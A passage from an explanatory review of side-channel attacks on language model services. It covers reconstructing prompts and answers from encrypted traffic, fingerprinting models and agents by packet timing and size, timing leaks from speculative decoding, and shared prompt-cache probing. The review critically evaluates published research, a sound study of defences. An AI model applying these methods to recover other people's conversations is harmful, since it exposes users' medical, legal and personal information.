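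Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on medical and legal questions. The medical questions came from DDXPlus, a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, and asked which disease on a given list best fitted the symptoms. The legal questions came from LEDGAR, a dataset of clauses from contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers targeted six systems, including DeepSeek's chatbot, the DeepSeek and GPT-4o APIs, and a chatbot built on GPT. They tested 100 victims per system and dataset, for a total of 1,200 conversations, each a single question and answer. The attack cost $55 in fees, and the reconstruction itself took about 150 hours of GPU time, or seven and a half minutes per victim.

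### Seventy per cent of what?

The paper reports that NetEcho recovered 65% of responses and 80% of prompts on the medical data, and 80% of responses and 55% of prompts on the legal data. Each percentage is an average of three similarity scores, which measure matching characters, shared words, and the cosine similarity of the recovered and original texts. The abstract's figure of 70% of "information" is the average of the four percentages, so it does not mean that an observer learns seven facts out of ten.

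Conversations in a narrow application resemble one another even before an attack begins. Zhang and colleagues also scored the stored conversations that NetEcho retrieved, before any reconstruction. Averaging their three scores in the same way gives the following comparison.

| Text | Retrieved examples | Reconstruction, one token per record | Reconstruction, several tokens per record |
|---|---|---|---|
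| Medical prompts | 80% | 85% | 81% |
| Medical responses | 57% | 73% | 59% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 54% | 53% |
| Legal responses | 63% | 91% | 74% |

On medical prompts, copying someone else's question scores 80%, and all the later work adds one to five points. The gain on legal responses is much larger. Knowing the length of each token clearly helps NetEcho a great deal there, since scoring 91% on all three measures requires getting most of the wording right. When records combine several tokens, medical responses score barely higher than the retrieved examples. The target systems in the last two columns also differ in other ways, so batching may not explain the whole gap.

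NetEcho used the victim's traffic to find the retrieved examples, so they are not a baseline without leakage. A random conversation from the same application would be a cleaner baseline, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. Such baselines can be high. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), a study of records stripped of personal details, found that an attacker's background knowledge alone revealed 20% of the information in medical records and 35% of that in chatbot conversations.

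### A threshold from a different setting

NetEcho's success rate has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the recovered text reaches 50% semantic similarity to the original, and 95% of their attacks meet this criterion. They took it from Weiss and colleagues, who had based it on a survey in which 100 people judged 50 pairs of sentences on whether the reconstruction revealed the content or topic of the original "in any way". Most answered yes for pairs with a cosine similarity above about 0.5.

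The 0.5 threshold is reasonable for general conversation, where two unrelated sentences rarely score that high. But in an application that only matches symptoms to diseases, unrelated conversations can easily pass it. The retrieved medical prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the victim's prompt, and the retrieved responses averaged 0.86. Zhang and colleagues also had their local model answer the victim's actual question without any traffic data, and that answer scored 0.86 too. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether an observer has learned about this patient or only knows the application in general.

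### The word that matters

Even in general conversation, a reconstruction can pass the threshold with the sensitive part wrong. In the 2024 experiment, one original sentence said that alcohol can harm liver function. T5 wrote "sleep patterns" instead, a difference that would matter a great deal to an employer or insurer, but the pair scored 0.66 and counted as a success. The corresponding words in the two phrases have the same lengths, so no analysis of that sentence's traffic could have distinguished them. Only context could have, and a stronger language model would make better use of it.

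Numbers and names are even harder to recover. "20 mg" and "80 mg" are the same length, and the surrounding sentence often doesn't show which is right. Such mistakes barely change the score. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with 20% in the right answer and 5% in the wrong one. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM-L6, from the family that Weiss and colleagues used for scoring, was right 50.6% of the time on the basic version of the test. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on physical quantities and found that similarity depended more on spelling than on size. Two popular models rated 2.5 metres as closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

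Attacks through other channels have the same problem. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovers prompts from a device's electromagnetic emissions and reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.82. The prompts shown in the paper all ask the model to say "hello" followed by one other word. Only that word varies, and the attack sometimes fails to recover it. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026), which recovers text from processor caches, uses similar measures.

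Privacy researchers in neighbouring fields have stricter ways to measure recovered text. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) leaves semantic similarity out of its main results because a paraphrase can score well without exposing the patient's text. It counts sentences that match exactly, and adds measures of partial overlap because one recovered diagnosis can do harm even if the rest of the sentence is wrong. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) counts recovered names and places, and finds that attackers restore full names less often than single names, so counting words alone would have overstated the leak.

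The NetEcho paper doesn't give such a count, though its medical data would suit one very well because DDXPlus lists each patient's symptoms, history and diagnosis separately. The closest measure is the classifier's accuracy in choosing among ten medical labels, which ranged from 73% on GPT-4o's developer interface to 98% on DeepSeek's chatbot. If the labels are diseases, as the set-up suggests, the observer could learn the most sensitive fact in the conversation quite reliably before NetEcho generated any text.

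### Rare topics and unusual clauses

Real conversations cover more than ten topics, and some topics come up far more often than others. Zhang and colleagues therefore expanded the legal test to 100 topics of widely varying frequency and 80,000 conversations, at a cost of $1,000. Clauses about company books, for example, were 0.6% as common as clauses about governing law. NetEcho met the success criterion on 97.9% of test conversations in one GPT-based system and 87.6% in the other. Among the most common topics, recovery declined as the number of examples fell, but among rarer topics it levelled off well above the baseline.

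The 5% of test conversations farthest from their nearest stored example scored lower than the rest but still averaged about 50% or better, and the improvement over the retrieved text was similar. A single classifier for both medicine and law made only 0.5% more errors.

These results address the worry about imbalance fairly well within one application. They don't show that the method would work on a general chatbot, because even the most unusual test item was a contract clause, and the observer had thousands of others to compare it with. *SkillWatermark* likewise attributes NetEcho's success to the structured vocabulary of specialist fields. In the 2024 experiment, which used broader conversation, the success rate fell by nearly half when the subjects were new. However, a narrow setting is realistic for services such as a hospital's symptom checker or a law firm's contract assistant, whose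 users have a good deal to hide.

### Compared with recognising a topic

Reconstruction can reveal far more than the yes-or-no answer obtained in Whisper Leak, but the observer needs more data and access beforehand. Whisper Leak trained its classifier on examples of one question and a varied set of other queries. T5 needed hundreds of thousands of answers in the target chatbot's style. NetEcho needed the victim's own application, a language model that splits words in much the same way as the target's, and permission to keep sending queries. Neither reconstruction method requires the observer to choose a forbidden subject in advance. T5 perfectly reconstructed a sentence about the effect of Greece's economic crisis on small businesses in Athens, although its training data did not include that topic.

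A topic classifier can return no answer, but a language model produces readable text even when it is wrong. T5, for example, reconstructed a sentence about cider in Normandy as one about coral bleaching. An observer without the original needs some way to tell correct reconstructions from incorrect ones, and NetEcho offers a partial solution. Its local model assigns noticeably lower probabilities to its text when the classifier has picked the wrong topic, and the software then tries the next most likely topics. This catches errors like coral in place of cider, but would probably miss 80 mg in place of 20 mg, because both doses fit the traffic and the model may assign a normal probability to either.

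## Traffic recordings that identify the model, the agent and the user

An on-path observer who learns nothing about the wording of a conversation may still find out which model is answering, which agent a user has opened, or what kind of task a team of agents is working on. The largest such experiment is a benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues published in September 2026. In its main test, a classifier that saw only the times, sizes and directions of packets picked the right model out of ten about 96% of the time. Scores on recordings of commercial agents are lower but still high. The evidence that traffic reveals anything about the user is much weaker because it comes from surveys and simulated users.

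### Ten models and sixty prompts

For the first part of the benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues sent each of 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times per model in separate sessions, for a total of 60,000 recorded exchanges. The prompts covered six categories, with ten in each: summarisation, programming, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanation and adversarial requests. For the second part, they recorded teams of AI agents working on tasks from ten fields, such as bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it summary statistics of each recording, such as the median gap between packets.

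The paper's abstract gives higher accuracies than the body does for the same three tasks.

| What the classifier infers | Abstract | Body | Setting in the body | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, out of ten | 97.7% | 95.7% | Traffic in both directions | 10% |
| Prompt category, out of six | 76.7% | 67.4% | Answer traffic only, model already known | 16.7% |
| A team's task, out of ten | 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% | All traffic statistics, for two ways of organising the team | 10% |

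Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain the differences. The lower figures are safer to use because their set-up is known. The model identification test used one recording for each pair of model and prompt, 600 in all, and the classifier was tested on prompts that were not in its training data. Its accuracy of 95.7% means that it misidentified the model in 26 recordings.

### Why bursts give the model away

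Pouryousef and colleagues sorted their 168 statistics into six families to find out which traces of the model matter most. They trained the classifier on each family alone, then on the other five.

| Family | Statistics | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
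| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Total traffic volume is a poor guide to which model is running because it depends mostly on the question. Any model writes more when asked for an essay than for a sum. Burst statistics keep details that a total loses: how many bytes travel before the direction changes, how long that takes, and how long the pause is before the next burst. Because they already combine size with timing, adding separate size and timing statistics barely helps the classifier. The burst family also has by far the most features, which partly explains its high score when used alone. Removing each family in turn is a better test, and only removing the burst statistics lowers the score.

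The server in the benchmark streams each piece of text separately, so the sizes and timing of its messages depend on how the model splits words, how often it writes long lists and how fast it computes.

### Measuring the leak in bits

A classifier's accuracy depends partly on how good the classifier is. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore also estimated the mutual information between the traffic X and the identity of the model M, which is the amount by which seeing the traffic reduces uncertainty about the model:

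I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X)

H(M) is the uncertainty about the model before the observer sees any traffic, and H(M | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, so picking one of ten equally likely models takes log₂(10) = 3.32 bits. They estimate that the byte counts of bursts in the answer supply 3.02 bits, which leaves 0.30, and that the gaps between packets supply 1.68 bits.

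Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If *e* is the share of wrong guesses, then

H(M | X) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(9)

where h(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term is the uncertainty about whether a guess is wrong. The second is the uncertainty about which of the nine other models is right if it is. With 0.30 bits remaining, *e* must be at least about 3%, since at that error rate the terms are about 0.20 and 0.10. No classifier that uses only these burst sizes can therefore exceed about 97% accuracy. The random forest reached 86.9%.

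A better classifier might not close the ten-point gap, because the 97% upper limit from Fano's inequality may be unachievable. A related result in information theory limits the best possible classifier's error rate to half the remaining uncertainty in bits, which is 15% here. The best achievable accuracy is therefore between 85% and 97%, and the random forest may already be close to it. Both limits depend on the estimate of 3.02 bits, which treats the burst statistics as independent of one another once the model is known. Pouryousef and colleagues removed near-duplicates first, but any remaining overlap could make the estimate too high.

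Much of this information may come from the length of the model's name. The size of the smallest burst in an answer hardly varies for a given model and takes eight distinct values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that it reflects records specific to each model, such as metadata. The model's name is an obvious candidate, because OpenAI's streaming format, which many open-source servers copy, repeats the name in every chunk. As printed in the paper, the ten names also have eight distinct lengths, from 10 characters for XtraGPT-3B to 25 for AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B. Three names are 20 characters long, including those of the two models that the classifier confused most often, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B. Name length alone would provide 2.85 bits of information and allow 80% accuracy.

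The match could be a coincidence, and the server may have used other names. If name length does explain the match, the benchmark partly measures a leak that a provider could close by using names of equal length. Pouryousef and colleagues also infer that further training changes a model's fingerprint, because the classifier almost perfectly separated two models built on the same base, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B. The name-length explanation would weaken that inference, since the two names differ in length by seven characters.

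### Other wordings, temperatures and networks

Name length cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt. They took this technique from LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model by querying it. When they varied the models' temperature, accuracy showed no steady trend. It was 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5.

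The paper presents both changes as lightweight countermeasures, but it is doubtful that they offer much protection. The classifier was trained on recordings from one fixed set-up, and an observer who expects varied wording can include it in the training data. The results are more informative about ordinary use. Real users phrase their questions in many different ways, so an observer with a narrow training set should expect accuracy nearer 70% than 96%. Adding more candidate models reduced accuracy less, from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with twenty.

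All of these models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. Pouryousef and colleagues ran them on their own server, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. They recorded the traffic at the earliest point where an observer could see it. An internet provider sees the packets later, after other equipment has delayed or regrouped them.

Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, measured how much a longer network route obscures a model's token timing. They first ran 16 small models on one machine and found that each had distinctive timing. The average gap between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 9.9 for a Gemma model with nine billion, and each model's gaps varied by about a millisecond or less. They then placed the models in Qatar and the client in Sweden. The average gap between packets rose to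 between 57 and 176 milliseconds, with a spread of 100 to 306, and the differences between models could no longer be seen by eye. A constant delay does not lengthen gaps, so the route was probably bundling roughly 13 to 21 tokens into each packet. A neural network given 36 statistics of the traffic could still recognise most of the models.

The same method worked on ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which Alhazbi and colleagues used through the companies' websites. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

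F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average was 85% on recordings from another day, 74% on another network and 71% through a virtual private network, which adds a relay and another layer of encryption. Many errors confused models from the same company. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, so the fingerprints are out of date, but the decline from one condition to the next is probably more durable.

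Identifying the model is rarely harmful in itself, and the network address often reveals the company anyway. It is more useful as a first step towards inferring the topic of a conversation. In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or trained a separate topic classifier for each service, so an observer needs to know which one to apply. Alhazbi and colleagues propose that customers also use model identification to check whether a reseller that advertises its own advanced model is secretly forwarding their prompts to another company's model. They assume that the reseller will not disguise the timing with random delays, because these would degrade the service. That seems optimistic, since a dishonest reseller might well accept a slightly slower service.

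### What kind of request it was

In the benchmark's test of prompt categories, summarisation prompts had a median encrypted size of 1,388 bytes, compared with 78 to 283 for the other categories, because they usually include the text to be summarised. Given only the requests, a classifier reached 51.7%, largely from their length. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore treat the answers alone as the more demanding test. With only the answers, the classifier reached 67.4%, slightly more than the 65.1% it reached with traffic in both directions.

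This result is an average over ten classifiers, one for each model, with a standard deviation of 11 points between models. The classifiers correctly identified 80% of summarisation requests but only 53% of programming requests, which they often mistook for mathematics. Answers to both tend to proceed in steps and arrive at a similar pace. Each classifier was trained on 48 prompts and tested on the other 12, in rotation. Each category has only ten prompts, so another ten mathematics questions could give a noticeably different figure.

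### Tools and files leave larger traces

An agent's traffic gives an observer more information than a chatbot's does. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, a separate project from NetEcho, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded agents in OpenAI's store of customised chatbots, called GPTs. The tools run on OpenAI's computers, so an observer near the user sees the effects of the tool calls but not their traffic. A web search produces one burst during the retrieval and another during the summary. An agent that draws diagrams sends a description of the layout and pauses while an outside service draws it, then the browser makes several more requests. An agent that generates images sends some text, pauses and then causes a large burst. A plain text answer produces a fairly even flow.

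These differences are much coarser than the length of a word, so they can remain detectable when a provider groups tokens or pads messages. Zhang and colleagues' attack, AgentPrint, divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction per slice. A neural network then learns the pattern from these 7,200 numbers.

Zhang and colleagues selected 50 of the most popular GPTs and prepared 150 prompts for each, partly by asking the GPTs to describe their functions and suggest requests. They then ran the conversations through an automated browser in Singapore. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the 50 GPTs.

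| | Traffic with the agent service only | All traffic during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User opens only agents on the list | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| User may open other agents | 0.812 | 0.848 |

The right-hand column includes images and scripts from other companies, as well as websites that the agent recommended. The automated browser followed a recommended link half the time. Part of the gain therefore comes from ordinary website fingerprinting, though a user who clicks such links would expose the same clues.

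The agents on the list were also easier to recognise than a random selection would have been, because Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs that used no tools or other special functions, as well as text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters. Among the remaining agents, the classifier most often confused general-purpose text agents with one another. A simpler classifier that recognised only five kinds of behaviour, such as generating an image or analysing a document, has an F1 score of 0.924 in the paper's main text and 0.889 in its appendix.

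The test with other agents is not very realistic, because only 428 of its 7,739 recordings (5.5%) came from agents outside the list of 50. OpenAI's store held 755,297 GPTs in October 2024, and even among the 500 most popular, the top 50 received only two thirds of the visits. An observer would meet unlisted agents far more often than the test did, and each one could cause a false alarm. An employer looking for unapproved agents would face the same difficulty.

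### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, the pattern of their cooperation may reveal the task. In the benchmark's second part, Pouryousef and colleagues organised teams of two to five agents either as a star, where a central planner assigns the work and combines the results, or as a graph, where every agent communicates directly with every other. The observer sees only the traffic between the agents and the language model, not the messages among the agents.

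Ten fields with 15 tasks each, two forms of organisation and up to 15 repetitions give at most 4,500 runs. Pouryousef and colleagues report 2,838 successful runs in the abstract but 4,070 in the methods section, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. They do not reconcile the numbers, so it is unclear how many runs the accuracies are based on.

With all 247 traffic statistics, the classifier identified the field in 85.3% of graph runs and 86.0% of star runs. The most useful statistic in both was the size of the bursts that agents sent to the model. Request length may again explain part of this accuracy, because the ten fields come from different collections of tasks, and a legal contract is longer than a debate motion. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all statistics about size and volume, accuracy fell to 54.0% for graphs and 58.7% for stars, which is still more than five times the 10%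 expected by chance. These lower figures are the better measure of how much the workflow itself reveals.

Traffic from just one agent in the team was enough for 66.5% accuracy when the agents were arranged in a graph and 78.0% when they were arranged in a star. With up to four agents visible, accuracy rose to 84.3% and 85.9%. Changing the arrangement between training and testing reduced accuracy more than limiting the view to one agent. A classifier trained and tested on the same arrangement reached 83%, but one trained on graphs and tested on stars, or the reverse, reached only 52%. Companies can arrange their agents in many other ways, and an outsider will rarely know which arrangement a company uses.

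Pouryousef and colleagues ran all the agents on the same three-billion-parameter Llama model and recorded its traffic on the machine's loopback interface, which a computer uses to send data to itself. Using one model ensured that differences in the traffic came from the tasks. This setup doesn't show how well the attack would work on a company's agents, which may use several commercial models and share a connection with the rest of the office.

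### From the agent to the person

The agents someone uses may reveal a good deal about them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to assess what opening each of 12,432 GPTs reveals about a user. The model classified 3,184 as pointing directly to an occupation, 110 to a state of health and 25 to a political orientation. The researchers then tried to infer each user's occupation from their list of favourite agents. For each occupational group, they scored how well each agent suits the group's work and added up the scores, giving more weight to the agents the user relies on most.

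The correct group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real ones. With twelve groups, three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time. (The paper's text mentions twelve groups but its tables list eleven, which would make it 27%.)

Neither test involved users' traffic. For the simulated users, one language model generated a working day in each occupation and another selected the agents that such a worker would use. The 49 real people picked the agents they would probably use at work in a survey and ranked their top five. Zhang and colleagues then added random errors to the lists to imitate an observer who recognises agents with 86.6% accuracy. The figure for simulated users covers only occupations in which language models can help with much of the work. Across all 923 occupations in the American government's database, it drops to 58.9%.

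Chance is also too weak a baseline for the survey, because the groups were very unequal in size. Of the 49 people, 13 were managers, 12 were technologists and 8 were clerks or service workers. Naming those three groups every time, without looking at anyone's agents, would be right for 33 people, or 67%, and the method's 69.1% is only about one person more. The method's first guesses are better evidence, because they were right 46% of the time, while always guessing "manager" would have been right 27% of the time. Among the simulated users, the three largest groups made up 52%, so the method's 73.9% is a clearer gain. But a language model that chooses agents for a simulated doctor probably shares many assumptions with the one that judged which agents suit medical work.

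In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) likewise used AI agents in place of people. They wrote 15 personas, such as a price-sensitive shopper and an impatient skimmer, and had the agents browse ten websites in character. From 1,000 consecutive packets, a classifier chose correctly among the 15 personas and an "other" category about 84% of the time. When an agent played a persona outside the list, the classifier assigned it to one of the 15 in 34.4% of cases. Real people behave less consistently than agents following a written persona, so the result is weak evidence about human browsing. It is more relevant to AI agents that browse on someone's behalf, since it suggests that their traffic can reflect their instructions.

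## Response-time experiments on speculative decoding and shared caches

Some of the timing differences that observers exploit come from techniques providers use to speed up models. Speculative decoding speeds up an answer when its next words are easy to guess, and a prefix cache shortens the wait when a prompt begins like an earlier one, so the time saved depends on the text. On open-source servers, researchers have used these differences to pick a medical question out of a list of 50 and to rebuild stored prompts. They achieved less in timing experiments on live services, where they told two known prompts apart, recognised a broad topic, and detected whether someone had recently sent a particular text. The largest providers now keep each account's cache separate, but customers of some intermediaries still share a cache.

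### Several tokens per round

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. A large model can check several proposed tokens in little more time than it takes to produce one, because it can score them all at once. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) explains how speculative decoding uses this. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks them, keeps those before the first disagreement and discards the rest. In the usual version, the large model also adds one token of its own, so every round produces at least one token.

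Suppose the small model guesses three tokens per round and each number is one token.

| Round | Counting upwards | Listing random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guesses 1, 2, 3, all right. Output: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Guesses 17, 42, 8, all wrong. Output: 63 |
| 2 | Guesses 5, 6, 7, all right. Output: 5, 6, 7, 8 | Guesses 20, 50, 11, only the first right. Output: 20, 94 |
| 3 | Guesses 9, 10, 11, all right. Output: 9, 10, 11, 12 | Guesses 7, 31, 66, all wrong. Output: 38 |

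Three rounds produce twelve numbers in one case and four in the other. If a round takes 40 milliseconds, twelve numbers take 0.12 seconds when counting and about 0.36 seconds when listing random ones. More generally, if each guess is right with probability *a*, the average output per round is

1 + a + a² + a³

because a guess counts only if all the guesses before it were right. That is 3.4 tokens when *a* is 0.9 and 1.4 when *a* is 0.3.

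Speculative decoding generates more tokens per round for a stock phrase than for an unusual drug name, so an answer might advance by 4, 4, 1, 2, 1 and 4 tokens in successive rounds. If the server sends each round's tokens in one message, an on-path observer can estimate these counts from the message sizes. If it sends each token separately, a round with several tokens appears as a burst of packets followed by a gap.

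### Picking one question out of fifty

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested how well this pattern identifies a question. They took 50 questions about diseases from a public medical dataset, sent each to a model up to 30 times, and trained a random forest on the sizes of the resulting packets. They then recorded each question five more times and used the classifier to identify which of the 50 it was, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

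| Scheme | Source of the guesses | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of past conversations | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
| LADE | Word sequences from the model's own output | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE | The model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% | No result given |

The headline figures seem to combine results from two sets of questions. BiLD reached only 52% on the first set at a temperature of 0.8. The body of the paper reports 95.2% for BiLD on the second set, in which every question begins "What are the symptoms of". The second set is in some ways more interesting, because the classifier had to distinguish diseases rather than styles of question.

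Accuracy fell sharply when the observer did not have the exact questions. For the last column, Wei and colleagues trained on the original wording and tested on paraphrases. In another experiment, they trained on questions about 50 common diseases that GPT-4o had listed without reference to the test, and counted a guess as correct if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the real one. The classifier succeeded 35–36% of the time against REST and 23–25% against the other two prototypes, compared with 6% for picking a disease at random. The prototypes still leak information, but such an observer would be wrong about two times in three at best, and even a correct guess might not name the right disease. Because every test question was about a disease, the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle other conversations.

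REST, BiLD and LADE ran as research prototypes on local machines. For EAGLE, Wei and colleagues rented a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user and ran vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Packet sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time, but gaps between packets did so only 14.4% of the time, and 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server. The size scores are exactly the same with and without the simulated load, so the researchers probably reused them rather than measuring again. They grouped packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other into one round of speculation, so heavy congestion could blur the size signal too. Making every token look equally long does not hide the pattern of speculation, because the number of tokens per packet still varies.

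A customer can also extract text from REST's store without intercepting network traffic. REST looks up the latest words of an answer in its store and proposes whatever followed them there, so a customer who sees several tokens arrive together can infer that the sequence was in the store. Wei and colleagues asked the model to continue phrases they had already recovered, and collected 35,000 distinct sequences in 20 minutes and 200,000 in three hours, at more than 25 tokens a second. The store held 120,000 public conversations, so the experiment exposed no secrets. The counts don't show how many of these sequences were just common phrases. A provider can avoid the problem by putting only public text in the store.

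### Timing tests on ChatGPT and Claude in 2024

Carlini and Nasr had already shown that live services leaked information in a similar way. They could measure whether easy text came faster without knowing which shortcuts a company used. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long on easy requests as on hard ones. A later preview was 10% faster on easy requests, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them.

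They then trained classifiers on recordings of encrypted traffic from live services.

| Choice | Service | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 numbers or 50 random ones | GPT-3.5, developer interface | 94.7% | 50% |
| One of two known prompts, from gaps alone | Claude 3 Opus, developer interface | 60% | 50% |
| The same, with gaps corrected for packet size | Claude 3 Opus, developer interface | 100% | 50% |
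| Medical or programming question | ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 79% and 82% | 50% |
| Language, out of ten | ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 49% and 48% | 10% |

The correction for Claude was necessary because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token had its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the researchers could work out the number of tokens from the packet's size and then line up the timings of different recordings.

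An observer rarely knows that a user will send one of exactly two prompts, so the website results are closer to a real threat. Those experiments used packet sizes as well as the gaps between packets, and the topic test had only 40 questions, each sent 20 times, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the questions instead of the two subjects. On open-source servers, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical from programming conversations after several exchanges, with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy depending on the shortcut. They also recovered phone and credit card numbers on these servers, but the attacker had to be able to add text to the victim's prompt and make the victim send it repeatedly.

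Their live results are now mostly of historical interest. The accuracy of a classifier trained on GPT-3.5 fell to chance within a month, probably because OpenAI changed how it served the model, but the attack on Claude remained effective over the same period. Whisper Leak has since tested many more services.

### How long the whole answer takes

Streaming is not essential to a timing attack. Because a model writes one token after another at a fairly steady pace, the total response time is roughly

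T = time to the first token + n × time per token

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used T to estimate *n*, and *n* to infer what the answer was about. For instance, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative and explains each decision may write longer explanations for one label. On OpenAI's live GPT-4o service, response time revealed the label with 74.7% success. With the exact token count, which a streamed answer can reveal, success was 86.9%.

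Translation leaks the target language in much the same way, because models split some languages into more tokens than others. Suppose two 300-byte translations use 60 and 120 tokens. At 20 milliseconds per token, they take 1.2 and 2.4 seconds. An observer who sees the size and the time can calculate 5 and 2.5 bytes per token and compare these figures with those of known languages. Zhang and colleagues ran three open-source translation models on rented servers and identified the language with 76% to 83% average precision.

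The observer has to know which task the application performs and, in the translation test, the original language. These assumptions are reasonable for a specialised service but not for a general chatbot. Sending the answer in one piece does not prevent the leak from a specialised service.

### A quicker reply to a familiar opening

Before generating a response, a model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token. In most current models, these results depend only on that token and the ones before it. A prefix cache reuses them, so if two prompts share their first 4,000 tokens, the server processes only the rest of the second prompt. The prompts must match exactly from the start, and changing the first word makes the stored results useless. A semantic cache instead stores finished answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning, so the model may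 not have to run at all.

A customer who shares a prefix cache can test a guess about another customer's prompt by sending the guess and timing the first token of the reply. This can be hard, as measurements in *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) show. Fahey sent 4,096-token prompts through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, to a model hosted by Fireworks. The first token took an average of 428 milliseconds to arrive for a new prompt and 386 milliseconds for one whose first 95% another account had just sent.

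If single reply times are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the best rule is to call anything under 407 milliseconds a hit, and it is right only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 independent timings raises this to 85%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

Getting independent timings is the difficult part, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guessed text into the cache and a second attempt will then be quick whether or not anybody else sent it. To repeat the test, the attacker must wait for the entry to expire and for the victim to send the text again. This is plausible for an application that uses the same instructions all day, but not for a private question asked once. Longer prompts make a single attempt more reliable because a hit saves more time.

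Even when a cache hit is certain, it reveals only that someone sharing the cache sent the text recently, not who sent it. This could still matter to a company checking whether a competitor is using a leaked set of instructions, or to someone checking whether a particular confidential document is in circulation.

### The audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, ran such tests on live services in September and October 2024. They avoided the problem of repeated measurements by acting as both customers and using new random text each time. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters between one and 25 times. Another then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers timed the replies to 250 of these second prompts and to 250 entirely new ones. They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov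 test, which finds the largest difference between the shares of replies that arrived within any given time. They reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests. A test with 25 preparatory requests cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

| Result from response times | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cache shared among all customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replicate |
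| Cache shared only within an organisation | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

OpenAI appears twice because its chat model GPT-4o mini kept each organisation's cache separate, as its documentation promised, while its embedding model text-embedding-3-small shared a cache between organisations. Azure's cache sharing involved the same embedding model. DeepSeek, in the last row, shows that a timing audit can miss a cache. The company used one and reported the number of reused tokens in its replies, but Gu and colleagues could not detect a saving in response times. The reported numbers confirmed that DeepSeek did not share the cache between users.

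The test of the embedding model also indicated that it is a decoder, not an encoder, which OpenAI had never published. Prompts with the same beginning and different endings got quicker replies, so the system was reusing results from the shared beginning. This is possible in a decoder, where each token's results depend only on earlier tokens, but not in an encoder, where they depend on the whole text. The conclusion assumes that the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, which is a fairly safe assumption.

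Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the leak in its embedding model.

### Guessing a stored prompt word by word

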